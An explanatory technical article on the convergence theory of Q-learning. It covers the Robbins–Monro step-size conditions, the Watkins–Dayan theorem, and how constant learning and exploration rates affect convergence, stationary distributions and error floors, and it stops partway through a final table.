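# Constant learning rates and exploration rates: which convergence conditions they break and what guarantees are lost

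## Learning by trial and error, alone and among other learners

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can learn to act well from the consequences of its own actions. The program acts, receives a number that measures how well things went, and adjusts its estimate of what that action is worth, without being told which action was right. Engineers have used the approach to play Go, control robots and set prices.

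Some of these methods come with a mathematical proof that the program will reach the right answer if it runs for long enough. The classical proof for Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms, requires that the program's corrections shrink over time on a schedule that meets the Robbins–Monro conditions, that the program keep trying every action indefinitely, and that the rules of its world stay the same. People who build working systems often simply keep the size of the corrections and the frequency of random experiments constant, so that the program can keep adapting.

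### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

Researchers call the learner an agent and everything outside its direct control the environment. At each step, the agent observes the state, meaning its current situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward, a single number, and moves to a new state. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), illustrates this with an office robot that collects empty soda cans. The robot's state is its battery charge, high or low. On a high battery it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on a low battery it can also recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 each time the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

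Searching on a low battery might collect a can now but lead to a rescue soon after, so the next reward alone is a poor guide. The usual objective is the sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes next, 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 a step after that, so an endless stream of 1s adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent with γ = 0 would care only about the next reward.

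A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state. Under a given policy, the Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows the policy from then on. In a world with finitely many states and actions, some policy does at least as well as every other from every starting state. There may be several such optimal policies, but they all share the same Q-values, which a Q-learner tries to find. The can-collecting robot has five such Q-values, two for the high battery and three for the low. An agent that knows these values can choose the best action in any state without further planning, by picking the one with the highest Q-value.

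### The Q-learning update

The agent does not start with these numbers, and it does not know the probabilities that govern its world either. Christopher Watkins proposed a way round this in his 1989 doctoral thesis, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, published the full proof that it works. The agent fills its table with arbitrary guesses. After each step it corrects one entry, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

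new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − old Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state, and the maximum is over all actions b available in s′. The new evidence, r + γ × max Q(s′, b), is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The square bracket is the gap between this evidence and the old estimate. The learning rate α is the fraction of that gap that the agent closes at each update. Sutton and Barto call α the step size, while Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use "learning rate".

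Suppose an agent estimates the value of an action at 5. It takes the action, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state where the highest action value is 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, which is 3.2 above the old one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent adds a tenth of that difference to the old value, giving 5 + 0.32 = 5.32. Watkins and Dayan write the same rule as a weighted average, nine tenths of the old value plus one tenth of the new estimate, which also gives 4.5 + 0.82 = 5.32.

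If the evidence stayed exactly the same, each update would cut the remaining gap by a tenth, and the estimate would be about 7.08 after ten updates. But the reward may vary from one try to the next, the same action may lead to different states, and the 8 in the example is itself an estimate that later updates will change. A learning rate of 1 would replace the old value with the latest evidence, including its noise. A very small learning rate would average out the noise but take a long time to correct a bad first guess.

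The agent is solving an equation in which the correct Q-value of an action equals the average, over all possible outcomes, of the reward plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state. The agent cannot compute that average, but each step gives it one noisy sample. Solving an equation by making repeated small corrections from noisy measurements is called stochastic approximation, and the convergence theory of Q-learning is a branch of it.

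Because its formula takes a maximum, Q-learning updates its estimates using the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes that action. It can therefore estimate the value of the best behavior while the agent behaves quite differently, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

### Choosing what to try

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates best can get stuck on a worse one. Sutton and Barto tested this on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions, a single state and noisy rewards. This agent found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its early samples of the best action were disappointing and it never tried that action again. Its average reward levelled off at about 1 per step, when about 1.55 was possible.

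The most common remedy is the ε-greedy rule. With probability ε, called the exploration rate, the agent picks one of its k actions at random, each with equal probability. Otherwise it takes its best-rated action. Because the random pick can also land on the best-rated action, the agent takes that action with total probability 1 − ε + ε/k. With ten actions and ε = 0.1 this is 0.91, and in Sutton and Barto's test the learner with that setting never picked the best action more than 91% of the time, however much it had learned. With two actions and the same ε, the probability is 0.95.

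The exploration rate determines which table entries receive new evidence, and the learning rate determines how far that evidence moves them. A designer can hold either rate constant while shrinking the other, and the two choices have different mathematical consequences.

### Fixed and changing environments

An environment is fixed if its rewards and transition probabilities do not change over time, even if individual outcomes are random. The can-collecting robot may start a search with a high battery and end with a high or low one, but the environment is fixed as long as the odds stay the same. If the robot's employer moved to a building where people drink less soda, the environment would be non-stationary. The correct Q-value of searching would fall, and estimates from the old building would be too high. Sutton and Barto give an exercise with a ten-action problem that changes gradually.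 The true value of every action shifts by a small random amount at every time step, so there are no fixed values to learn.

Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies to a fixed environment, where the average reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action, and those dependencies never change.

### Games, best responses and the prisoner's dilemma

The environment may also contain other agents. Game theory studies such situations, and calls the agents players, their rewards payoffs and their policies strategies. Its most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual names for the four payoffs: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the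 punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating against a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The most common values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies* also uses.

| One player's payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
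| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against the given strategies of the others. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response to cooperation, since 5 beats 3, and also to defection, since 1 beats 0. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each player's strategy is a best response to the rest. Nash (1951) defined this equilibrium in *Non-Cooperative Games* and proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided that players may choose at random among their strategies. The only equilibrium of the single-round prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

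In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round and can base their moves on what happened before. A player using the grim trigger strategy, for example, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating with this player forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting once earns 5 and then at best 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Cooperation is therefore a best response, and two grim trigger players are in equilibrium. With these payoffs, that holds whenever the discount factor is at least 0.5. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but the players earn much less in it.

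A Q-learner can play the repeated game without any change to its update rule. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, let each player's state be the pair of moves from the previous round. With four states and two actions in each, a player's table has eight Q-values. Each player is an independent learner: it learns from its own actions and rewards and treats the other player as part of the environment. Nash's definition of equilibrium keeps the other players' strategies fixed while one player optimizes. Two independent learners revise their strategies at the same time, so results about a single learner do not automatically carry over to games.

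### Four kinds of guarantee

Mathematicians prove several kinds of result about learners like these, and a very small example shows how the results differ. An agent has one action and no future rewards to consider. A fair coin decides whether its reward is 1 or 0, so the correct value of the action is 0.5.

The strongest result is almost-sure convergence, which means that the estimates settle on the target with probability one. The plain average of all the agent's flips so far has this property. An endless run of heads is conceivable, but its probability is zero. Watkins and Dayan proved a theorem of this kind for the whole table of Q-values, using the phrase "with probability 1". Later papers, such as *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021), often use "almost surely", which means the same thing.

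If the agent instead uses a constant learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 moves to 0.55 after heads and to 0.45 after tails, so the estimate never settles. But the probability that it lies in any given range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, approaches a fixed value as the flips continue. The estimate then converges to a stationary distribution, meaning that the probabilities of its possible values stop changing. "Stationary" here describes the distribution of the estimate, not the coin's fixed probability of heads. Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, proved this kind of convergence for Q-learning in a fixed environment when the constant learning rate is small enough.

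A high-probability statement bounds the chance that an estimate is off by more than a given margin after a given number of updates. For instance, after 1,000 coin flips, the plain average lies within 0.05 of the correct value with a probability of at least 98%. This does not imply that the estimate will stay within the margin forever.

A time average is the share of time a process spends in some condition, or the average of a quantity over a long run. Two players who cooperate in three of every four rounds never settle on one action, but their long-run cooperation rate is 75%. Meylahn and Schäfer use a time average they call occupation time, the fraction of time the players spend in a given combination of strategies.

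An estimate that converges almost surely to its target also has the right long-run average, but an estimate can have the right average without converging. With a constant learning rate, the coin-flipping agent's estimate averages 0.5 over the long run and never stops moving. All four results are much harder to prove for a Q-learner with many states, or for two Q-learners facing each other, and the proofs depend on how the learning rate and exploration rate behave over time. Which of these guarantees still hold when both rates are constant?

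## The Robbins–Monro conditions and the convergence theorem for Q-learning

The conditions on the learning rate are almost forty years older than Q-learning. They come from experimental statistics, where researchers wanted to find the setting that gives a desired average result when individual runs are noisy.

### The root-finding problem of 1951

Suppose a laboratory wants to know the dose of a drug at which half of all animals respond. Each animal has its own threshold, and a test shows only whether the animal responded to the dose it got. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, gave a rule for choosing one dose after another so that the doses close in on the right one. They stated the problem generally. An experiment at level x produces a random result with average M(x). The experimenter does not know the function M, and wants the level θ at which M(θ) equals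 a given target c. The rule is

next level = current level + αₙ × (c − observed result)

where αₙ is the learning rate at the nth trial. In the drug example c is 0.5, and the result is 1 if the animal responds and 0 if it does not. Take αₙ = 1/n and a first dose of 10 milligrams. If the first animal responds, the next dose is 10 + 1 × (0.5 − 1) = 9.5. If the second does not, the next is 9.5 + ½ × (0.5 − 0) = 9.75, and if the third responds, the dose falls again to 9.58.

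The Q-learning update has the same form. The level is the Q-value, the result is the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence, and the goal is to find the Q-value at which that gap is zero on average.

Robbins and Monro assumed that the results are bounded and that M either rises through the target with a positive slope or jumps across it. They also required the squares of the learning rates, α₁² + α₂² + …, to have a finite sum and the ratios αₙ/(α₁ + … + αₙ₋₁) to have an infinite sum. Later authors usually replace the condition on the ratios with a simpler, equivalent one, that the rates themselves have an infinite sum. If the rates had a finite sum, the ratios would too, since each ratio is at most αₙ/α₁. If the rates have an infinite sum, the ratios from any trial onwards add up to at least 1, so their sum is also infinite.

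Under these conditions, Robbins and Monro proved that the mean squared distance between the level and θ goes to zero. The probability of being off by more than any given margin then also goes to zero, but this is weaker than almost-sure convergence. For example, suppose an estimate is exactly right at trial n except for an independent 1-in-n chance of being off by 1. Its mean squared error is 1/n, which goes to zero, but with probability one it is wrong infinitely many times, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite.

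Blum's *Approximation Methods which Converge with Probability one* (1954) closed this gap by proving that the levels converge to θ with probability one. Blum's *Multidimensional Stochastic Approximation Methods* (1954) gave conditions for the same kind of convergence in systems with as many equations as unknowns. A Q-learner has to solve such a system, with one equation for each entry in its table.

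### What each condition does

The coin-flipping agent, whose correct estimate is 0.5, shows why the conditions are there.

Suppose first that αₙ = 1/n². These rates add up to only π²/6, or about 1.64. In the drug experiment each correction is at most half the learning rate, so the search can move the dose by at most 0.82 milligrams in total. If it starts at 10 and the right dose is 20, it will never get there. In the coin-flipping example, the first rate is 1, so the agent's estimate after one flip is simply that flip. Later updates multiply the first flip's weight by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. The product of all these fractions is 1/2, so that weight never falls below half of the total. An agent that starts with heads ends up at 0.75 on average, and one that starts with tails at 0.25. The estimate does settle, but on a value that depends on the first few flips.

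With αₙ = 1/n, the rates add up to infinity, but it takes 12,367 of them to pass 10. The update is (n − 1)/n times the old estimate plus 1/n times the new reward, which is the formula for a running average. The sequence heads, tails, tails, heads gives estimates of 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. Every flip has the same weight, and the estimate converges to 0.5 by the law of large numbers.

A constant rate of 0.1 also has an infinite sum, so the agent can correct a starting guess of any size. But the newest flip always has a weight of 0.1. At least one of the two possible rewards is always 0.5 or more away from the estimate, so every flip has at least an even chance of moving the estimate by 0.05 or more. With probability one, moves of that size happen infinitely often, so the estimate does not converge. It keeps fluctuating around 0.5, in a band that narrows as the rate gets smaller.

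| Learning rate at update n | Sum of the rates | Sum of their squares | Estimate of the coin's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | 1.64 | 1.08 | Settles on a value that depends on early flips |
| 1/n | infinite | 1.64 | Settles on 0.5 |
| 0.1 | infinite | infinite | Never settles |

The constant rate fails here only because the rewards are noisy. If the coin had heads on both sides, the estimate would converge to 1.

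### How the sum of squares limits the noise

Robbins and Monro's proof tracks one quantity, the mean squared distance bₙ between the level at trial n and the root θ. Putting the update rule into the square gives

bₙ₊₁ = bₙ − 2αₙdₙ + αₙ²eₙ

Here dₙ is the average of (xₙ − θ) × (M(xₙ) − c), where xₙ is the level at trial n. It measures how strongly the average correction pulls the level towards the root, and it is never negative because M is below the target to the left of θ and above it to the right. The noise term eₙ is the average squared difference between the result and the target, which is bounded because the results are bounded. The effect of dₙ is proportional to the learning rate and the effect of eₙ is proportional to its square, so the effect of the noise shrinks faster as the rate falls.

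Summed over all trials, the noise terms in this equation come to at most a constant times the sum of the squared rates, which is finite. Since bₙ cannot fall below zero, the pull terms cannot add up to more than the initial distance plus this total noise. Both sums are finite, so bₙ must approach some limit. If that limit were above zero, the level would stay away from the root and the pull would persist. Because the rates sum to infinity, the pull terms would then also add up to infinity, contradicting the finite bound. The limit is therefore zero. Robbins and Monro used the ratios at this last step because the pull per unit of distance may weaken as the levels move further out, and the sum of the past rates limits how far they can have moved.

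This argument controls averages over all possible runs. Modern proofs show that a single run converges with probability one by tracking the accumulated noise. The proof in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) considers the running total of the terms αₙζₙ, where ζₙ is the random error in the nth sample. Each error has mean zero given everything that came before, so the total is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a series of fair bets. A martingale with finite total variance converges with probability one. Here the variance is at most a constant times the sum of the squared rates, which is finite, so the total noise added over any later stretch shrinks to zero as the run goes on.

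One flip of the coin has a variance of 0.25. With rates of 1/n, the noise terms after the thousandth update have a total variance of about 0.00025, or a standard deviation of about 0.016. With a constant rate of 0.1, each update adds 0.0025 to the total variance, so every thousand updates add 2.5.

### Which conditions are necessary

Together the two conditions are sufficient for convergence, but the finite sum of squares is stricter than it needs to be. For the coin-flipping agent, the mean squared error vₙ of the estimate follows an exact formula:

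vₙ = (1 − αₙ)² × vₙ₋₁ + αₙ² × 0.25

Because of the last term, the error cannot vanish unless αₙ goes to zero. The rates must also have an infinite sum, because otherwise the initial guess or an early flip keeps a fixed share of the weight forever. Their squares do not need a finite sum, because the factor (1 − αₙ)² shrinks the noise left over from earlier flips. The martingale argument leaves out this shrinking. When the rate falls slowly, vₙ stays close to αₙ/2 times the variance of one flip, so vₙ goes to zero whenever the rate does.

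Lauand and Meyn (2024), in *Revisiting Step-Size Assumptions in Stochastic Approximation*, proved that with learning rates proportional to n^(−ρ), the estimates converge with probability one for every ρ between 0 and 1, even though the squares of the rates have a finite sum only if ρ is above ½. The theorem allows noise that depends on its own past, as it does when an agent moves from state to state, but it assumes that without noise the updates would lead to the solution from any starting point. The rates must still have an infinite sum. A constant rate corresponds to ρ = 0, where convergence fails.

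A learning rate that falls even more slowly than any of these can go to zero without guaranteeing convergence with probability one. For example, if the noise is Gaussian and the rate falls as 1/log n, the mean squared error still goes to zero, but errors of a fixed size recur forever, though more and more rarely.

Learning rates that decay slowly can also make estimates less accurate. Statisticians often average the estimates from a long run, which at best makes the mean squared error fall in proportion to 1/n. Lauand and Meyn found that averaging can fail to achieve this rate when ρ is below ½, if the noise has memory and its size depends on the current estimate. The average then has a bias proportional to the learning rate. With ρ = 0.25, the mean squared error falls only as 1/√n, so a hundred times more data reduces it by a factor of ten. They also simulated a small linear problem, with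 300 runs of 300,000 updates for each exponent. Averaged estimates were close to the theoretical optimum for exponents of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75, but an exponent of 0.15 did badly, and its learning rate was still above 0.07 at the end of the run.

### The three premises of the Q-learning theorem

A Q-learner faces two complications that the drug laboratory did not. It updates only one table entry per step, and the evidence for that entry includes its own estimate of another one. Watkins and Dayan proved that the whole table still converges to the correct Q-values with probability one. They assumed bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1 and a separate table entry for every pair of a state and an action. They also mentioned that Q-learning may fail to converge if the agent stores its estimates in another form. Beyond these technical assumptions, the theorem has three premises:

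- For each state–action pair, the learning rates at the updates of that pair add up to infinity, and their squares add up to a finite number.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The environment is fixed.

Watkins and Dayan called infinitely many visits to every state-action pair the most important condition. The requirement that the learning rates sum to infinity already implies it, because every rate is below 1 and a pair that the agent stops visiting therefore has a finite sum. Separating the two conditions is still useful because different design choices break them. An agent that keeps trying every action in every state with a constant learning rate of 0.1 violates only the requirement that the squared rates have a finite sum. The visit condition fails if the agent stops trying an action after poor early results, even with a suitably decaying learning rate.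 Neither choice affects whether the environment is stationary.

A constant exploration rate is compatible with the theorem as long as the agent can keep reaching every state, because the theorem does not require the agent to become greedy. It does not even require the steps to form one continuous path through the environment.

The learning rates must also have an infinite sum for each state–action pair, counting only the steps at which that pair is tried. Suppose the learning rate at step t is 1/t, and the agent tries some pair only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It tries that pair infinitely often, but the rates it uses there are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, …, which add up to only 2. If the rate were 1/n on the nth try of that pair, the sum would be infinite.

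Watkins and Dayan's theorem covers both methods of counting, provided the learning rates for each pair satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. Most practitioners count total steps. Antrobius and Zhang (2026), in *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks*, call this count a global clock and call a separate count for each state or pair a local clock. They argue that theorists favored local clocks mostly for convenience, because local clocks balance the updates across states. If an agent follows a fixed policy that keeps returning to every pair, it visits each pair in a steady share of its steps, and the conditions then hold with a global clock too. With discounted rewards, Antrobius and Zhang know of no algorithm that converges with a local clock and diverges with a global one.

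The choice of clock affects convergence for one algorithm that evaluates a given policy when the agent's goal is to maximize average reward per step without discounting. The algorithm also has to learn the average reward, at a speed set by a separate parameter. With a local clock, where the learning rate depends on the number of visits to the current state, it converges for every positive value of that parameter. With a global clock, where the learning rate depends on the total number of steps, it diverges for some values. A theorem about one version of the learning rate therefore does not automatically apply to another, even when both meet the Robbins–Monro conditions.

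### Two ways to prove it

Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. The agent records each step's state, action, reward, next state and learning rate on a card. The cards form a deck with the latest on top, and the bottom card holds the initial guesses. To play an action in a state, a player searches the deck from the top for a card with the same state and action, then tosses a coin whose probability of heads is the learning rate on that card. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom gets the initial guess and the game ends.

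The Q-values in the agent's table are exactly the values of the best play in this game. The proof must still show that the game becomes more and more like the real world as the deck grows. Because the learning rates have an infinite sum, a player becomes less and less likely to reach the bottom card without replaying a step. The finite sum of their squares ensures that the cards replayed for each action together reproduce the true average reward and transition probabilities.

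If the learning rate on the kth card for a given state and action is 1/(k + 1), a player who searches for that pair is equally likely to end up with any of its cards, including the bottom one, so the game draws on all of the agent's experience. If the rate is always 0.1, the player has a 10% chance of ending up with the newest matching card, 9% for the next, 8.1% for the one after, and about 90% for the latest 22 together. However large the deck grows, the game depends mostly on about two dozen recent samples, and its odds change with every new card.

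Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, found the card game "very clever" but difficult to extend, and gave a new proof that treats Q-learning as stochastic approximation. He first had to extend the existing theory, which did not cover Q-learning. His proof uses the discount factor to show that the errors in the table shrink. Suppose that every entry is within 10 of its correct value and the discount factor is 0.9. The only error in the average evidence comes from the estimate of the next state, which is multiplied by 0.9, so the average evidence for every entry is within 9 of the correct value. Because the rates add up to infinity, the updates eventually bring every entry almost within 9, and the condition on the squares makes the remaining noise negligible. Repeating the argument brings every entry almost within 8.1, then 7.3, and so on towards zero.

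This proof also covers unbounded rewards with finite variance, and agents that choose actions based on what they have learned so far. It allows several processors to update the table using outdated values, as long as they eventually discard old information. Tommi Jaakkola, Michael Jordan and Satinder Singh developed a proof using stochastic approximation at about the same time, as Tsitsiklis acknowledged.

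### A machine-checked proof

Proofs of this kind are easy to get wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists several published proofs with serious gaps, including one in a peer-reviewed paper whose erratum concerns a main result. Zhang wrote the first complete proof of Q-learning's almost-sure convergence in Lean, a programming language in which the computer checks every logical step. Other researchers had already formalized a general stochastic approximation theorem in two similar systems, Coq and Isabelle, but had not formalized the convergence of Q-learning.

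Zhang's proof relies mainly on an inequality much like Robbins and Monro's equation for bₙ. The inequality says that the expected next value of an error measure, given everything that has happened so far, is at most (1 − Tₙ) times its current value plus a constant times Tₙ². If this holds and the Tₙ satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, the error goes to zero with probability one.

The machine-checked theorem is narrower than the ones proved on paper. It requires the learning rate at step t to be 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between ⅔ and 1, and the agent to follow a fixed policy that keeps visiting every state–action pair. The limits on ν come from the method of proof, and Zhang also formalized a version for independent samples that allows any rates satisfying the Robbins–Monro conditions. The restriction to a fixed policy is more serious, since an ε-greedy agent changes its policy whenever its best-rated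 action changes. Zhang expects that case to need major changes to the framework. Tsitsiklis's proof covers it, if the agent visits every pair infinitely often and the rates for each pair satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions.

Zhang used language models, but judged in November 2025 that the models could not have done the project alone. Less than a year later, *ProofLoom* (2026) introduced a fully automated system of AI agents that translates published convergence proofs for stochastic optimization, a closely related field, into Lean. When a proof stalls, the agents can prove a missing fact, try a different approach or rebuild the formal description of the algorithm.

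### How slow the 1/n schedule is

A schedule can satisfy all the Robbins–Monro conditions and still be far too slow to use. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) analyzes how the time Q-learning needs depends on 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. Learning rates of 1/t and of 1/t^ω, where ω is between ½ and 1, both satisfy the conditions. With 1/t, the time grows exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), and a simple example in the paper shows that no better analysis could remove the exponential growth. With 1/t^ω, the time grows only polynomially.

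The problem appears even in an environment with one state, one action and a reward that is always zero. The correct Q-value is 0, and the agent starts with an estimate of 1. The target of each update is γ times the current estimate, so an update with learning rate α removes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the error. With γ = 0.99 and a rate of 1/k at the kth update, the tenth update removes a thousandth of the error and the thousandth update removes a hundred-thousandth. After n updates, the error is still about n^(−0.01). The estimate is an equal-weight average of all the targets so far, and most of those targets were computed from the agent's early, wrong estimates.

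| Learning rate at the kth update | Updates to halve the error, γ = 0.9 | Updates to halve the error, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/k | about 530 | about 7 × 10²⁹ |
| 1/k^0.6 | 23 | about 4,300 |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k) | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 693 |

The schedule 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k) also falls in proportion to 1/k in the long run, but it starts to fall much later when the discount factor is high. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) analyzed a rescaled linear schedule of this kind for a version of Q-learning that updates the whole table at every step. For a deliberately hard problem, the predicted number of updates needed to get within ϵ of the correct values grows as 1/((1 − γ)⁴ϵ²). Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 then multiplies the number of updates by 10,000, which is still far less than the exponential growth under the 1/k schedule.

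The example has no noise, so the table shows only how fast each schedule corrects a bad first guess. A constant rate does this well without being adjusted for the discount factor. With noisy rewards, the first three schedules would still converge to the correct value, while the estimate under a constant rate would quickly get close to it and then keep fluctuating.

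## A constant learning rate in a fixed environment: fluctuation, error floor and bias

In a fixed environment, the estimates of a learner with a constant learning rate keep fluctuating, but their long-run error provably stays within a radius that shrinks with the learning rate, and their averages obey a central limit theorem. In Q-learning, even the average over an infinitely long run is usually slightly wrong, and this error can be much larger when two actions are equally good.

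### Estimating an average reward

Estimating an average reward is the simplest case. Let the reward have mean m and variance σ², which are 0.5 and 0.25 for the coin-flipping agent. After the nth reward Yₙ, the error of the estimate xₙ is

xₙ − m = (1 − α)(xₙ₋₁ − m) + α(Yₙ − m)

Each update removes a fraction α of the old error and adds noise with a mean of zero. After n updates, the average error is therefore (1 − α)ⁿ times the starting error. It falls below 1% of the starting error after 44 updates at α = 0.1, and after 459 updates at α = 0.01.

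The mean squared error v follows the same formula as the coin's in the previous section, now with a constant α. In the long run the shrinking and the fresh noise balance, so that v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ², which gives

v = ασ²/(2 − α)

A plain average of N rewards has a variance of σ²/N, so the constant-rate estimate is as accurate as a plain average of (2 − α)/α rewards, which is 19 rewards at α = 0.1 and 199 at α = 0.01. After a million flips of the coin, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 has an estimate no more accurate than the plain average of 19 flips. Its typical error is 0.115, compared with about 0.0005 for the plain average of all million flips.

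For a fair coin with α = ½, the stationary distribution of the estimate is uniform between 0 and 1. Each flip halves the estimate and adds ½ for heads. In binary, this makes the new flip the first digit after the point and shifts the older digits one place to the right, so after many flips the estimate's digits are random. The uniform distribution has variance 1/12, which matches the formula.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation*, proved that for a wide class of problems the long-run error at small learning rates is approximately normal, with a spread proportional to √α. They also bounded the distance between the true distribution and the normal one. Their result requires the average correction to pull the estimate back in proportion to its error. If the pull fades faster than that near the solution, as it can when minimizing a function with a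 very flat bottom, the spread scales with a different power of α and the distribution is not normal.

Because the spread is proportional to √α, halving the typical error requires a learning rate one quarter as large, and the agent then takes four times as long to forget its first guess. The best compromise depends on how long the agent will run, with longer runs favoring smaller rates. Suppose the first guess is off by 10, the noise has a variance of 1 and the agent receives 1,000 rewards. The best constant rate is then about 0.0065, which gives a final mean squared error of about 0.0035, compared with 0.001 for a plain average.

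This trade-off remains when the agent averages several rewards before each update. Li and Wu (2026), in *Moment-Accurate Gaussian Mixtures for Constant-Step Stochastic Approximation*, showed that with batches of B samples the fluctuations scale as √(α/B). With α = 0.1 and B = 10, the coin-flipping agent is as accurate as a plain average of 190 flips. But each update uses ten flips, so the agent forgets its first guess about as slowly per flip as it would with a learning rate of 0.01 and no batches.

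### Why a Q-learner has a stationary distribution

The coin-flipping agent's estimate is a Markov chain, a process whose next value depends only on its present one and on chance. A Q-learner's table is not a Markov chain by itself, because two agents with identical tables can be in different states, and their next updates will then change different entries. The table and the agent's latest transition (its state, its action and the next state) together form a Markov chain.

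A constant learning rate keeps the rule of this chain the same at every step. With a rate of 1/n, the same table and the same transition would produce a smaller change at step 1,000 than at step 10. Zhang and Xie's convergence proof relies on the rule staying constant, and it shows that the stationary distribution is the same for any starting values. The proof requires a small enough learning rate and a fixed policy that keeps reaching every state–action pair without falling into a regular cycle.

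Their proof compares two agents that start with different Q-tables and then receive the same experience. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and corresponding entries of the two tables differ by at most 10. Both agents see the same reward, so it cancels out when we compare their updates. Their best Q-values for the next state also differ by at most 10. After an update, the entry therefore differs by at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.9. Once the agents have updated every entry, the largest difference between the tables is at most 9.9, and it keeps shrinking geometrically.

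Zhang and Xie then let the second agent start with a table drawn from the distribution of the first agent's table after one step. The gap between the two agents then limits how much the distribution of the table can change from one step to the next. Since that gap shrinks geometrically, the changes add up to a finite amount, and the distribution must approach a limit.

The speed of convergence depends on how often the agent tries its rarest state–action pair. Zhang and Xie prove that, after an initial period, the squared distance between the current and the stationary distribution falls by at least a fraction (1 − γ)μα/2 per step, where μ is the share of steps at which the agent tries that pair. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and μ = 5%, the bound halves about every 2,800 steps. Doubling the learning rate would halve that time.

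In other kinds of problem, a constant-rate learner can have more than one stationary distribution. Li and Wu study stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, where the average correction can be zero at several different points. In one of their examples, the process can never leave the region around the point it started near, so its long-run behavior depends on where it starts. Discounting rules this out for a Q-learner with a fixed policy, because the updates pull every table towards the same correct one.

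### The error floor

Carolyn Beck and Rayadurgam Srikant published the first bound on the mean squared error of constant-rate Q-learning in 2012, in *Error bounds for constant step-size Q-learning*. Results on the stationary distribution came later. According to Zhang and Xie, a later analysis tightened the bound by a factor at least as large as the number of entries in the Q-table, which is 64 for a grid of 16 squares with four moves in each.

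The tightened bound is the sum of two terms. One is the squared starting error, which shrinks by a fixed percentage per step. The other is a floor proportional to α times the mixing time, which is the number of steps the agent needs before its position is almost independent of where it was before. The mixing time grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so the typical long-run error is roughly proportional to √α, as it is for the coin.

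In *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, Lee, Hu and He (2021) derived another bound for constant learning rates by comparing the error with the paths of two simpler systems, one always below it and one always above it.

A designer can use such bounds to choose a learning rate and run length. A theorem in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2026) gives a learning rate and a number of steps after which, with any chosen probability, every entry of the table is within w of its correct value. The rate is w²/(4096H³L), where H is 1/(1 − γ) and L is a logarithm that depends on the size of the table, the length of the run and the required confidence. Halving w requires a learning rate about a quarter as large and about four times as many steps.

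These guarantees require much smaller learning rates than practitioners use. For a table with eight entries, a discount factor of 0.9, a target accuracy of 0.1, 95% confidence and a rarest pair tried in 5% of steps, the formula gives a learning rate of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, whereas practitioners often use 0.1. Zhang and Xie's bound on the variance of the stationary distribution is also overly cautious, with a leading constant of about 77,000 if the correct values go up to 10 and the rewards up to 1. Such bounds show how the error scales with the learning rate and the discount factor, but finding its actual size for a given problem requires simulation.

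Zhang and Xie also split the mean squared error of a constant-rate Q-learner into three parts:

| Part of the error | What it measures | Over time | When α is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization error | How far the average estimate still is from its long-run value | Falls geometrically | Falls more slowly |
| Variance | How widely the estimates scatter around their average | Levels off | Levels off lower, roughly in proportion to α |
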